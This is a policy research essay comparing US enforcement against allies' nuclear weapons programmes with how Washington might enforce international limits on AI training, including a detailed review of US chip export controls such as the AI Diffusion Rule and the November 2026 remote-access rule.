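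After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington wanted to supply the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being" (quoted by the historian Hal Brands in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68*, 2017). Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and obtained the waiver from Congress that year.

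Congress provided that American aid would end if Pakistan tested a weapon, and in 1982 and 1984 Reagan set "red lines" against reprocessing, assembling a device, testing, passing on sensitive technology and enriching uranium beyond 5 per cent. Power reactors commonly use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while a bomb typically needs about 90. In July 1982 Reagan sent General Vernon Walters to tell Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistani efforts to buy weapons technology. The administration was worried partly because publicity could endanger the aid, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. By 1984 American officials were debating whether to enforce the red lines at all, as Burr (2015) documents in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*.

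Reagan made his second Pressler certification in October 1986. The following week, the press report *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* said that intelligence the administration considered reliable showed dramatic recent progress towards a weapon. A US official insisted that the certification did not imply approval of the programme.

The facts became harder to avoid in July 1987, when American officers arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman who had tried to use bribery to get an export licence for a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges. He also wanted beryllium, a metal used in bombs. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the Solarz amendment clearly applied and wanted Reagan to cut aid to Pakistan. State Department officials replied that talks with Moscow over Afghanistan were at a critical stage. Their lawyers considered whether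 the president could wait for the criminal trial to finish, and Adelman suspected that they would "lawyer their way around" the law.

In August, Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent, although Zia had promised Reagan to stay below 5 per cent. Zia laughed it off and said the Americans would have to take his word. The National Security Archive (2013) documents contain no sign that Washington cut anything in response. New aid lapsed for a time that autumn, but only because the Symington waiver had expired.

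On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts. On the same day Reagan certified to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Twelve days later the State Department's intelligence chief wrote that the smuggling network could not exist without government "approval, protection, and funding". Reagan accepted much of this assessment in January. He invoked the Solarz amendment against Pakistan but waived it in the same decision, arguing that cutting aid would harm American strategy and probably would not stop the programme. Representative James Leach had said the previous summer that the law put so much pressure on an administration that a waiver was "virtually inevitable".

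### Why the aid stopped in 1990

George H. W. Bush did not renew the Pressler certification in 1990, and most American aid to Pakistan ended that October. Senator Larry Pressler said in a speech (Congressional Record, 1995) that Bush "could no longer certify" and that 28 F-16 fighters Pakistan had ordered were not delivered. Pakistan also owed the United States storage fees for weapons it had bought but could not collect. A 1996 law allowed the president to forgive those fees.

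Most likely, the evidence about Pakistan's bomb became harder to explain away just as Washington's need for Pakistan was fading, after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. The withdrawal alone fits the dates only loosely. The U.S. Code lists another presidential determination in October 1989, eight months later, and in March 1990 Bush waived the Symington amendment so that aid could run until April 1991, which suggests he still planned to provide it. An arms control official had warned in December 1987 that the relationship would probably not survive the Afghan war unless Pakistan accepted meaningful limits.

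The cut-off did not make Pakistan give up its weapons. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, and the Glenn amendment then required sanctions on both. By October, Congress had authorised the president to waive many of them for a year, and he did so on 1 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. Congress later made the authority indefinite. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and on 22 September he waived the Symington, Glenn and Pressler sanctions (Carnegie Endowment, 2001). In 2008, India got a wider exemption, from the rules on nuclear trade.

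Pakistan's nuclear programme kept advancing between 1979 and 2001, while the United States repeatedly imposed and lifted penalties. The laws did force presidents to put their reasons in writing, and Reagan had to concede that the law applied before he could waive the Solarz penalty. But the White House still decided whether to punish, except when a president could not plausibly sign the certificate, and even then Congress could change the law.

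### Enforcement or tolerance?

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, find that the United States tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from getting the bomb. When that failed, it kept bargaining for lesser restraints: no tests, no public declaration, no assembled weapons and no transfers to other countries. Rabinowitz and Miller therefore reject the view that Washington simply made exceptions for its friends.

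Kennedy's letters and Carter's aid cut support the first part of their argument. The lesser restraints also had some value. Israel has never declared its weapons, and nobody has proved that it has tested one, though a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 raised suspicions. Brands thinks American pressure may have helped prevent a more open and destabilising introduction of nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Without a deal of this kind, Arab governments would have had a stronger reason to seek nuclear weapons of their own.

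Other historians think Rabinowitz and Miller overstate their case. Julia Macdonald suspects that Washington would have done more if these states had mattered less to it, for instance by making the Phantom jets conditional on Israel signing the NPT. Leopoldo Nuti argues that Cold War strategy took priority over non-proliferation whenever the two clashed. Rabinowitz's book on the deals can also support a harsher reading. Reviewing it in *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, Rajiv (2015) describes the United States as turning a "blind eye" to its friends' programmes as long as they did not test.

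Washington appears to have tolerated Israel's nuclear weapons after 1969. Nixon stopped demanding that Israel not have them and settled for a promise not to show them. That was close to the definition of "introduce" that Rabin had offered Warnke the year before. A secret, untested weapon suited Israel reasonably well, so its compliance is weak evidence of what Washington would have done if Israel had refused. Nixon also gave up his most useful threat before Meir had promised anything.

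Pakistan is a more mixed case. Carter enforced the rule in 1979, and Bush did in 1990, at significant cost to Pakistan. In between, Reagan let Pakistan enrich uranium beyond the limit he had set and kept sending aid. Pakistan did not test a bomb until 1998, but by 1990 Washington had already cut most of the aid it had threatened to withdraw, so fear of losing that aid cannot fully explain the delay. The 1990 penalty came only after American officials had spent years watching Pakistan acquire what it needed for a bomb.

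Secrecy made it easier for Washington to tolerate both programs. Reagan's officials worried about how publicity would affect aid to Pakistan, and Nixon made silence part of his deal with Israel. According to Cohen and Burr, no president since has publicly acknowledged that Israel has the bomb. As long as presidents stay silent, the White House doesn't have to make a finding about Israel's bomb.

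## What separated the allies it coerced from those it tolerated, and does the pattern carry over to AI?

West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear ambitions under American pressure, while Israel and Pakistan built the bomb and kept it. All five wanted American support, and each at some point faced the threat of losing it. The table compares them on six factors that might explain why the threat worked on only some of them. Several entries are rough judgements, especially those on Congress.

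| | West Germany | South Korea | Taiwan | Israel | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on US protection | Very high: treaty, troops, US nuclear weapons | High: treaty and troops | High, though without a treaty after 1980 | Low in the 1960s: no treaty, no troops | Moderate: arms and aid |
| Dependence on US technology | Moderate | High: reactors, fuel, loans | High: reactors and fuel | Low: France helped build Dimona | Low: its own plant, smuggled parts |
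| Progress of the programme | Nuclear industry, no weapons work | Small design team, no plutonium | Working reactor, small reprocessing laboratory | No plutonium in 1963, weapons by 1967 | Plant unfinished in 1979, weapons-grade uranium by 1987 |
| Did Washington need it for something more urgent? | Yes: NATO's front line | Less so after Vietnam | No: Washington was courting Beijing | Partly: Soviet influence in the Middle East | Yes, during the Afghan war |
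| Support in Congress | Little sign that it mattered | Weak: loans at risk | Strong on arms sales | Strong | Divided: sanctions laws, then waivers |
| Visibility | Open debate, no breach | Secret design work, traceable contract | Hidden until inspectors and a spy exposed it | Hidden, no proven test | Widely reported, no test until 1998 |
| Outcome | Signed the NPT in 1969 | Cancelled the plant in 1976, lapsed later | Closed the reactor in 1988 | Kept the bomb | Kept the bomb |

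Dependence on the United States fits the outcomes best. South Korea and Taiwan relied on Washington for their defence and for much of their nuclear power industry, while Israel in the 1960s relied on it for neither. France and Britain, which are not in the table, also fit the pattern. Lanoszka notes that the French economy grew about twice as fast as Britain's between 1950 and 1973, and that by 1965 France was converting surplus dollars into gold, which put pressure on the American currency. Charles de Gaulle had little to fear from American economic threats and kept a fully independent nuclear force. Britain was weaker and came to rely on American technology for its deterrent.

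Gerzhoy argues that military dependence matters more, while Lanoszka argues that economic and technological dependence does. The table can't show which is right, because South Korea and Taiwan depended on Washington in both ways. West Germany comes closest to a test, since it had more American protection than either country and less need of American technology. It signed the NPT, but only after fifteen years and under a new chancellor.

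The three that gave way were also further from a bomb, but the others' progress was partly a result of US leniency. Israel had not yet separated any plutonium when Kennedy wrote his letters in 1963, and Pakistan was still building its enrichment plant when Carter cut off aid. Both got much further once the pressure eased.

Washington's need for the country explains the timing of Pakistan's treatment better than anything else in the table. It explains West Germany's treatment poorly, since West Germany was probably the ally Washington most needed to keep. Taliaferro's version of this explanation, in *Defending Frenemies*, fits the Asian cases better. He argues that presidents from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush cared most about containing Soviet influence in the Middle East and South Asia, and about enlisting China against Moscow in East Asia, and that they coerced or accommodated each government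 according to what served those aims. The same Cold War strategy could therefore lead Washington to accommodate Pakistan and coerce Taiwan, whose bomb would have threatened the opening to Beijing. If Washington came to value an AI agreement with China as highly as that opening, it would have a similar reason to coerce its allies and partners.

Support in Congress doesn't explain which allies the United States coerced and which it tolerated. Taiwan had enough support there to secure a law on arms sales in 1979, yet Washington still shut down its nuclear weapons programme. Publicity doesn't explain the difference either, since American aid to Pakistan continued while newspapers wrote about its bomb. Publicity mattered mainly because it made it harder for a president to avoid a formal finding.

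Five cases prove very little. Even if each of the six factors were yes or no, they could combine in 64 ways, and the table covers at most five of them. The cases aren't independent, since Ford's officials dealt with South Korea and Taiwan in the same year, with the same Indian test in mind. "Coerced" and "tolerated" also describe only where each case ended: Kennedy threatened Israel, two presidents cut off Pakistan, and South Korea and Taiwan went back to forbidden work.

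### Did American policy become universal?

Nicholas Miller, who reviewed Gerzhoy's article, puts more weight on when a country sought the bomb. He argues that until 1964 Washington decided case by case and at times considered letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. Kennedy offered France missiles for its nuclear force if it would join the Multilateral Force. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debate Miller's argument about timing in a roundtable on his book *Stopping the Bomb*.

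China's test in October 1964 and India's in May 1974 then convinced officials that each new nuclear state would prompt others. If they were right, Washington could not let one friend build the bomb without leading several more states to seek it. Miller notes that in 1963 intelligence analysts thought India probably would not start a weapons programme if China tested, but just after the 1964 test they put the chances at better than even. From then on, he finds, the United States opposed the weapons programmes of all nine allied or non-aligned states that pursued the bomb.

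Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, doubts that the fear was new. He quotes a May 1957 memorandum in which the CIA considered it "almost certain" that West Germany would follow France. He also asks why Nixon was so unconcerned about proliferation only five years after the Chinese test. Miller accepts that presidents differ and thinks Nixon may have needed a test during his own presidency to take proliferation seriously.

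Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that the United States stopped most other countries from getting the bomb even after India's test, so one country's bomb can't have encouraged others as much as officials feared. In his view, exceptions were dangerous because Moscow would have answered them by arming its own friends, so both superpowers did better by restraining everyone. H-Diplo/ISSF summarises his work with Jane Vaynman as showing that the superpowers colluded partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly so that neither could exploit the other. This explanation is the most relevant to AI of those in the roundtable, because an AI limit would also rest on a bargain between two rivals.

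Jayita Sarkar questions whether US non-proliferation policy was universal. Johnson decided in 1966 to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions. Carter issued waivers so that reactor fuel could reach India despite a 1978 non-proliferation law, and his administration kept quiet about a flash over the ocean in 1979 that was suspected to be a nuclear test. Sarkar argues that a policy set aside whenever strategy requires is selective in practice. Miller replies that Washington threatened and imposed sanctions far more often after 1964, including on allies. He adds that Israel's bomb was less likely to prompt other countries to build their own because it was secret and untested.

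Miller seems right about Washington's opposition to proliferation, and Sarkar about how it punishes it. Washington objected to all five programmes in the table, but how severely it punished them depended on what else it wanted. Miller says only that it has opposed proliferation everywhere "at least rhetorically". Judging by that record, Washington would almost certainly complain if a partner broke an AI limit, but it would be much less certain to impose a penalty.

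### The allies that never started

The table includes only countries that had already shown an interest in the bomb, so it omits any ally that dropped the idea early because it feared American penalties. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this omission makes sanctions look much weaker than they are. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions believable, governments that depend on the United States have tended not to start weapons programs. Those that start anyway are mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions rarely change their behavior.

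According to the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent, once a programme had begun. Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions to judging a speed limit, which requires counting the drivers who slowed down as well as the tickets. South Korea and Taiwan were unusual because they began their programmes before the laws of the 1970s and did not expect sanctions, so the threat could still change their minds.

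It is hard to count the allies that the threat of American sanctions deterred from seeking nuclear weapons. Miller repeats Gerzhoy's finding that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but some of the other 15 may never have wanted them. Norway's leaders, for example, thought a bomb too expensive for a country that was still relatively poor. Miller therefore tests statistically whether dependence on the United States was associated with greater restraint after 1976, and finds that it was, even after accounting for NPT membership. Fuhrmann points out that the treaty took effect in 1970, which makes its general influence hard to separate from that of the sanctions laws.

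Lanoszka is more sceptical. The Symington amendment took effect in August 1977, yet the United States discovered and shut down a secret enrichment programme in Taiwan the following summer. He credits American intelligence. He concludes more broadly that it is easier to deter an ally from starting a nuclear programme than to make it stop one.

That would make an AI limit harder to enforce, because it would begin roughly where nuclear policy stood in the early 1970s. No American law yet penalises a friendly government for training a large model, so these governments have had no reason to hold back, and many already have large data centres. Washington would have to start with the harder task of stopping work already under way. Other governments would also judge from its first few cases whether the threat of penalties was serious.

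### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Under the NPT, the United States told its allies to forgo a weapon that it kept, but its nuclear weapons protected them too, so it had something to offer in return. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, describes these arrangements in the magazine Asterisk as transactional, with allies getting protection if they gave up their nuclear ambitions.

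A limit like MIRI's would also bind the United States. Allies could no longer complain that it was denying them what it allowed itself, but it would have less to offer them. It couldn't use advanced AI it had promised not to build to protect an ally, so the ally would have to trust the ban to restrain its enemies. If the limit let the United States keep more capable systems than its allies, it could offer them access in exchange for restraint, much as it offered nuclear protection.

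A ban that applied to everyone would also make a breach more serious. The United States still had a vastly larger arsenal after Israel built its bomb. But if American companies had limited their training runs to 10^24 FLOP and an ally trained a model with 10^26, the ally might overtake the United States. That risk would give the United States a strong motive to enforce the limit, although an administration might be tempted to ask for a copy of the model instead.

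A second difference is that a nuclear test is a visible event, while an AI threshold is an agreed number that a developer can pass without any visible sign. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, warns against overstating this difference, since most proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where the line lay. The cases here support her point. South Korea said its reprocessing plant was for study, and American officials argued with Israel over the word "introduce" and among themselves over whether Pakistan "possessed" a device. But a test could end the argument, as India's and Pakistan's did in 1998. Passing 10^24 FLOP in a training run may not settle anything, because experts may not agree that the resulting model is dangerous. Robichaud wrote in 2023 that nuclear inspectors know which activities to worry about, but that there was no such consensus for AI.

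The AI threshold would also have to change over time. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and the same amount would make a similar bomb today. But if better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years a developer could match a 10^24 FLOP model using only about 10^23 FLOP. Negotiators would have to lower the threshold roughly tenfold to cover that model, and an ally that had complied with the old threshold could fairly say that Washington had changed the rules.

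A breach of AI limits would also be harder to undo. In the 1970s American officials demanded that Taiwan hand over its plutonium, but a trained model is a set of files, and nobody can easily prove that a government has deleted every copy. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that many AI technologies are easy to replicate once someone has developed them. Washington took years to stop the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programs, while a forbidden training run could be over in days.

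Ownership would make enforcing AI limits against allies politically harder. South Korea's reactors were Korean-owned, so American firms stood to lose a future sale if Washington refused credits. American companies own many data centres in allied countries, and closing one would cut off income they already earn.

Dependence on American technology is the factor that carries over best to AI. Most countries need chips that Washington can control, much as South Korea needed reactors and fuel. Robichaud also thinks computing power is the most likely choke point, because inspectors can locate large clusters, though they would struggle to tell what the chips were doing. But a reactor needs fresh fuel, while an installed chip can run for years on local electricity. The United States therefore has the most leverage over a partner's computing before the chips arrive.

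### Questions to ask about each partner

- How much computing power does the country already have, and what could it train if American supplies stopped tomorrow?
- Does it rely on American forces or weapons, and would it believe a promise that they would stay if it complied?
- What does Washington currently want from this government more than it wants restraint on AI?
- Would Congress push a president to act, or protect the partner?
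- Who owns the data centres, and which American companies would lose money?
- Could Washington prove a breach in public, or could a president plausibly decline to find one?
- Has Washington ever penalised this government over its own conduct, with no Chinese customer involved?

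## How could Washington limit a partner's computing power, and when has it tried?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, has several ways to limit a partner's access to chips, but none lets it directly switch off a data centre in Riyadh or Warsaw.

BIS has twice written rules that restrict friendly countries' access to chips on a large scale. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped the computing power that most of the world could buy, but the government dropped it before anyone had to comply. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 sets no cap but requires licences for five countries that are under no US arms embargo.

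### Export licences and country groups

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a chip that can be exported to one group without a licence may need one for another. It is strictest with group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. This group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Under the chip rules, BIS treats Macau, a Chinese territory, the same way.

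Officials usually review a license application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. By changing this standard, BIS can open or close a market without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the same policy limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.

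A Chinese company can easily get around controls based only on destination by opening a subsidiary in Malaysia and buying its chips there. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) formally closed that route from 17 November 2023 by requiring a licence to supply any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, wherever the firm operates.

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, but if the buyer breaks them once the chips are installed, the most practical penalty is to refuse to license the next order. That threat is serious for a government halfway through building a data centre or waiting for a new generation of chips, but much less so for one that already has the chips it needs.

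### Chips made outside the United States

Many AI chips go from Taiwanese factories to their buyers without passing through an American port. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes one use of the rule. After BIS blacklisted two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, foreign factories needed an American licence to send those firms any chips.

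For advanced AI chips, the Diffusion Rule extended this claim from certain groups of countries to the whole world. BIS has since scrapped most of the rule but kept the worldwide claim, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington would therefore need to change only the licensing policy to stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a European data centre.

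A chip also remains under American jurisdiction after it is sold. Its owner may need a US licence to send it to another country or transfer it to another company in the same country. But to enforce this, officials have to find the chip. Earlier in 2026 Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested into where the company's Nvidia chips had gone. They found unused server racks with no processors, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. Indonesia helped the FBI because the suspicion was smuggling, and a government would be less likely to raid its own national AI laboratory for the Americans.

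### Conditions on approved data centres

In October 2024 BIS opened its "validated end user" programme to foreign data centres. Once an operator has met strict requirements on physical security and cybersecurity, exporters can supply it without a separate licence for each order, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. This gets chips to the operator faster and gives Washington a relationship with the operator, along with promises about what happens after delivery.

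The Diffusion Rule would also have required applicants to disclose their business ties to government and military bodies in embargoed countries, and the largest operators to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. With that information, an official would have known roughly how much computing power each approved company had, and where.

This gives BIS more control over installed chips than an ordinary licence does, because the operator has already accepted continuing obligations. BIS could also require the operator to promise not to train models above a set level. But if the operator broke that promise, BIS's remedy would again be to withdraw approval for future shipments, while the existing machines kept running.

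### Rented computing

A developer can rent time on someone else's chips over the internet instead of owning them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country without breaking US export law. The interim rule, issued in November 2026, narrows this exemption.

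Washington could act quickly on chips already in place only if the partner rented them. A cloud company can close a customer's account the same day, and the government can order an American company to do so. A partner that trained its models entirely on rented American capacity would be very vulnerable to a cutoff, which is a good reason for a government to want its own chips. But BIS would need a new rule to cut off a Saudi or Israeli developer, because the existing restriction covers only customers with headquarters or a parent company in an embargoed country.

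### Spare parts and software

Large clusters need repairs, replacement chips and software updates. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026), BIS assured legitimate data centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their existing chips. That wording suggests BIS believes it could order them to stop.

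Washington can also restrict software. In December 2024 BIS clarified its controls on software keys, the codes that let a customer run a licensed program, as part of rules meant to hold back advanced chipmaking in countries of concern. BIS can thus control permission to run a program, much as it controls the program itself.

If Washington denied a partner parts and updates, the partner's computing cluster would degrade over months or years. Failed chips would go unreplaced, and newer software might not run well. The pressure could force the partner to bargain, as South Korea did when its reactor loans were at stake, but it would act far too slowly to interrupt a training run that lasts a few days.

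### The AI Diffusion Rule

President Joe Biden's administration published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that sorted countries into three tiers.

The top tier had 18 members besides the United States: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies there could generally keep buying without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The exception did not cover companies whose parent was based outside the tier, so an Emirati firm could not avoid the limits by building in France.

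The embargoed countries and Macau made up the bottom tier, and the strict rules for them did not change. The middle tier held all the remaining countries, including Israel, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Switzerland and 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland, Portugal, Greece and Turkey. BIS had chosen the top-tier countries for their safeguards against diversion and because their industries were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A country did not need a defence treaty with the United States to be in the top tier, and having one did not guarantee a place. Washington proposed to ration chips to Poland, a treaty ally, but not to Taiwan or Ireland, which have no such treaty.

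Each middle-tier country could import chips under ordinary licences up to a fixed total for 2025 to 2027. BIS measured this total in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The cap was 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Because the cap applied to total performance, a country that bought faster chips would have been allowed fewer of them.

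BIS would presumptively approve applications below the cap and deny those above it. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) that a government could have its cap doubled if it gave Washington suitable security assurances. Chips that broke or left the country would no longer count toward the cap, so the country could replace them.

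The cap was looser than it sounds, because several kinds of purchase had separate limits:

- A single buyer could import about 1,700 H100s' worth of chips a year through an exception for small orders, without a licence.
- A company with approval for data centres in a particular middle-tier country could install the equivalent of 40,000 H100s there in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. Each approved company had its own allowance, and none of it counted against the national cap.
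- A company from a top-tier country could get one approval to build almost anywhere. It could place up to 7 per cent of its total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and no more than 25 per cent outside the top tier altogether. An American company also had to keep at least half at home.

The rule limited how many chips buyers could get without accepting closer American supervision, so it did not cap Poland or Israel at 50,000 chips in total. BIS set the allowances for nationally approved companies so that their clusters would stay about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Developers in the middle tier could build any model less advanced than those at the frontier.

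### Limits on models as well as chips

The Diffusion Rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying for the training. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 or more operations. It would presumptively refuse licences for exports outside the top tier. According to the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control exempted models with publicly available weights and closed models less powerful than the best public-weight model.

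These controls would have covered some foreign models. Under a new version of the foreign direct product rule, a closed model trained abroad on American-designed chips could have needed a US licence before its owner sent it to another country. A Polish developer could still have trained and used such a model in Poland.

A condition on cloud services came closer to restricting development itself, because it limited what a friendly country's developers could train on computers they did not own. Before buying chips under the top-tier exception, a company had to certify that it would not rent any customer from outside the top tier enough computing power to train a controlled model, unless BIS agreed. Without that approval, a German cloud company could not have sold an Israeli developer the capacity to train a closed 10^26 FLOP model, even if no Chinese firm had been involved.

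BIS justified this mainly by the risk of diversion and theft, and thought some risk remained even when the buyer was in an allied country with good export controls. It also wanted to preserve American technological leadership, and argued that slower diffusion would give experts time to understand the dangers of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread around the world. That last argument would support a limit on development, and it applies equally to models from friendly and hostile governments.

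Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the rule. That month President Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and from American allies and partners, according to Morrison Foerster. Repealing the text took another eighteen months.

The episode is good evidence that American officials can design a quantity limit for friendly states, down to quarterly allowances for each company, but poor evidence that they would enforce one. Biden's officials wrote the rule with days left in office, so their successors would have had to refuse the sales and deal with the complaints. Trump's officials gave it up before anyone had breached it. In South Korea's case, by contrast, the pressure eased only after the government cancelled a contract.

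### What 50,000 chips could train

Even if Washington had enforced the cap, a middle-tier country using only its ordinary allowance of 50,000 H100s could have reached the 10^24-operation threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft treaty in about 14 hours. At the 40 per cent efficiency used earlier for the 16-chip cluster, one H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 50,000 perform 2 × 10^19 a second and reach 10^24 in 50,000 seconds.

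The same sum for the other quantities looks like this:

| Quantity | H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster | 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| Diffusion Rule, small orders by one buyer in one year | 1,700 | 17 days | 5 years |
| Diffusion Rule, national cap | 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| Diffusion Rule, one nationally approved company in 2027 | 320,000 | 2 hours | 9 days |

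These times are for a single owner that connects all the chips well and uses them for nothing else. A country's 50,000 chips would more likely belong to several companies with customers to serve, so training would take longer. But a government that badly wanted a model could requisition the chips, and with only a tenth of them it would pass 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

The last column shows that the Diffusion Rule's national cap left a country room to train, in about two months, a model of the size whose weights BIS wanted to control. That is a problem even for the rule's own purposes. The cap would probably have achieved its aim of keeping a country behind the leading American companies, but the level that counts as behind rises as those companies advance. A treaty that banned training above a fixed level would need a much tighter cap. To be sure that a country could not reach 10^24 FLOP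 within a year, Washington would have to hold it to about 80 H100s, fewer than many universities and hospitals might want for lawful work.

A quantity cap could therefore enforce a strict development limit only by denying countries most ordinary uses of AI. MIRI's draft avoids this by allowing larger clusters in monitored facilities. A cap would be more useful if negotiators chose a far higher threshold, such as 10^27 FLOP, which 50,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach.

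### The rules since the withdrawal

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, exporters asked whether they still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned firms abroad, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The 2023 requirement for such firms had originally been separate, but the Diffusion Rule had made it part of the worldwide requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS said in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that exporters still needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), another law firm's note, warned exporters that they could not rely on a buyer's address in Singapore, Malaysia or the UAE.

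That still left the rental market open, and the November rule was meant to close it. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, days after reports that Megaspeed had passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. The BIS press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026), an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. The White House evidently decides how far to push chip controls, much as it decided how far to push Israel and Pakistan.

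BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Buyers that are American or have an American ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction, so a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to expand in Malaysia when an American competitor does not.

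Two of the five have formal security ties with Washington. Thailand is a treaty ally under the 1954 Manila Pact, and the United States designated it a major non-NATO ally in 2003. Brazil got the same designation in 2019 and belongs to the 1947 Rio Treaty, a mutual defence pact for the Americas, though few people in either capital would consider the relationship an alliance like NATO. Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia have neither a defence treaty with the United States nor the designation, but Singapore works closely with the American military, more so than the other two.

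Thailand's alliance with the United States did not exempt it from the new licence requirement. But Washington has asked it only to keep chips away from China, and the Thai government seems content with that. Ang quotes its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, telling CNBC that Thailand did not want to become a hub for moving American goods to China and would check data centres more closely. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other states' laws. Malaysia had already begun checking whether imported chips had been re-exported. These governments would probably be less receptive to a demand that they stop training their own models.

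The rule sets no ceiling for any of the five countries. BIS could impose one in practice by refusing applications once it thought a country had enough, but in early December the rule was barely two weeks old, and it was too soon to know how BIS would use it.

### Controlling what installed chips do

The furthest-reaching part of the November rule covers data centres and applies in every country. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company from an embargoed country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s, and counts linked data centres together so that an operator can't avoid it by splitting a large customer between buildings. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see, and will consider other applications case by case.

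The requirement still applies after the sale. A data centre operator that bought chips to serve European hospitals needs a US licence to rent them later to a Chinese developer above the threshold. Morrison Foerster says this holds even if the operator had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The firm considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable, so a court may eventually have to rule on how far this power extends.

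BIS also warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. It could blacklist the companies involved or temporarily bar exports to them. These penalties are about as severe as the middle rungs of the enforcement ladder, and BIS has said it will consider them against any country, with no exception for allies.

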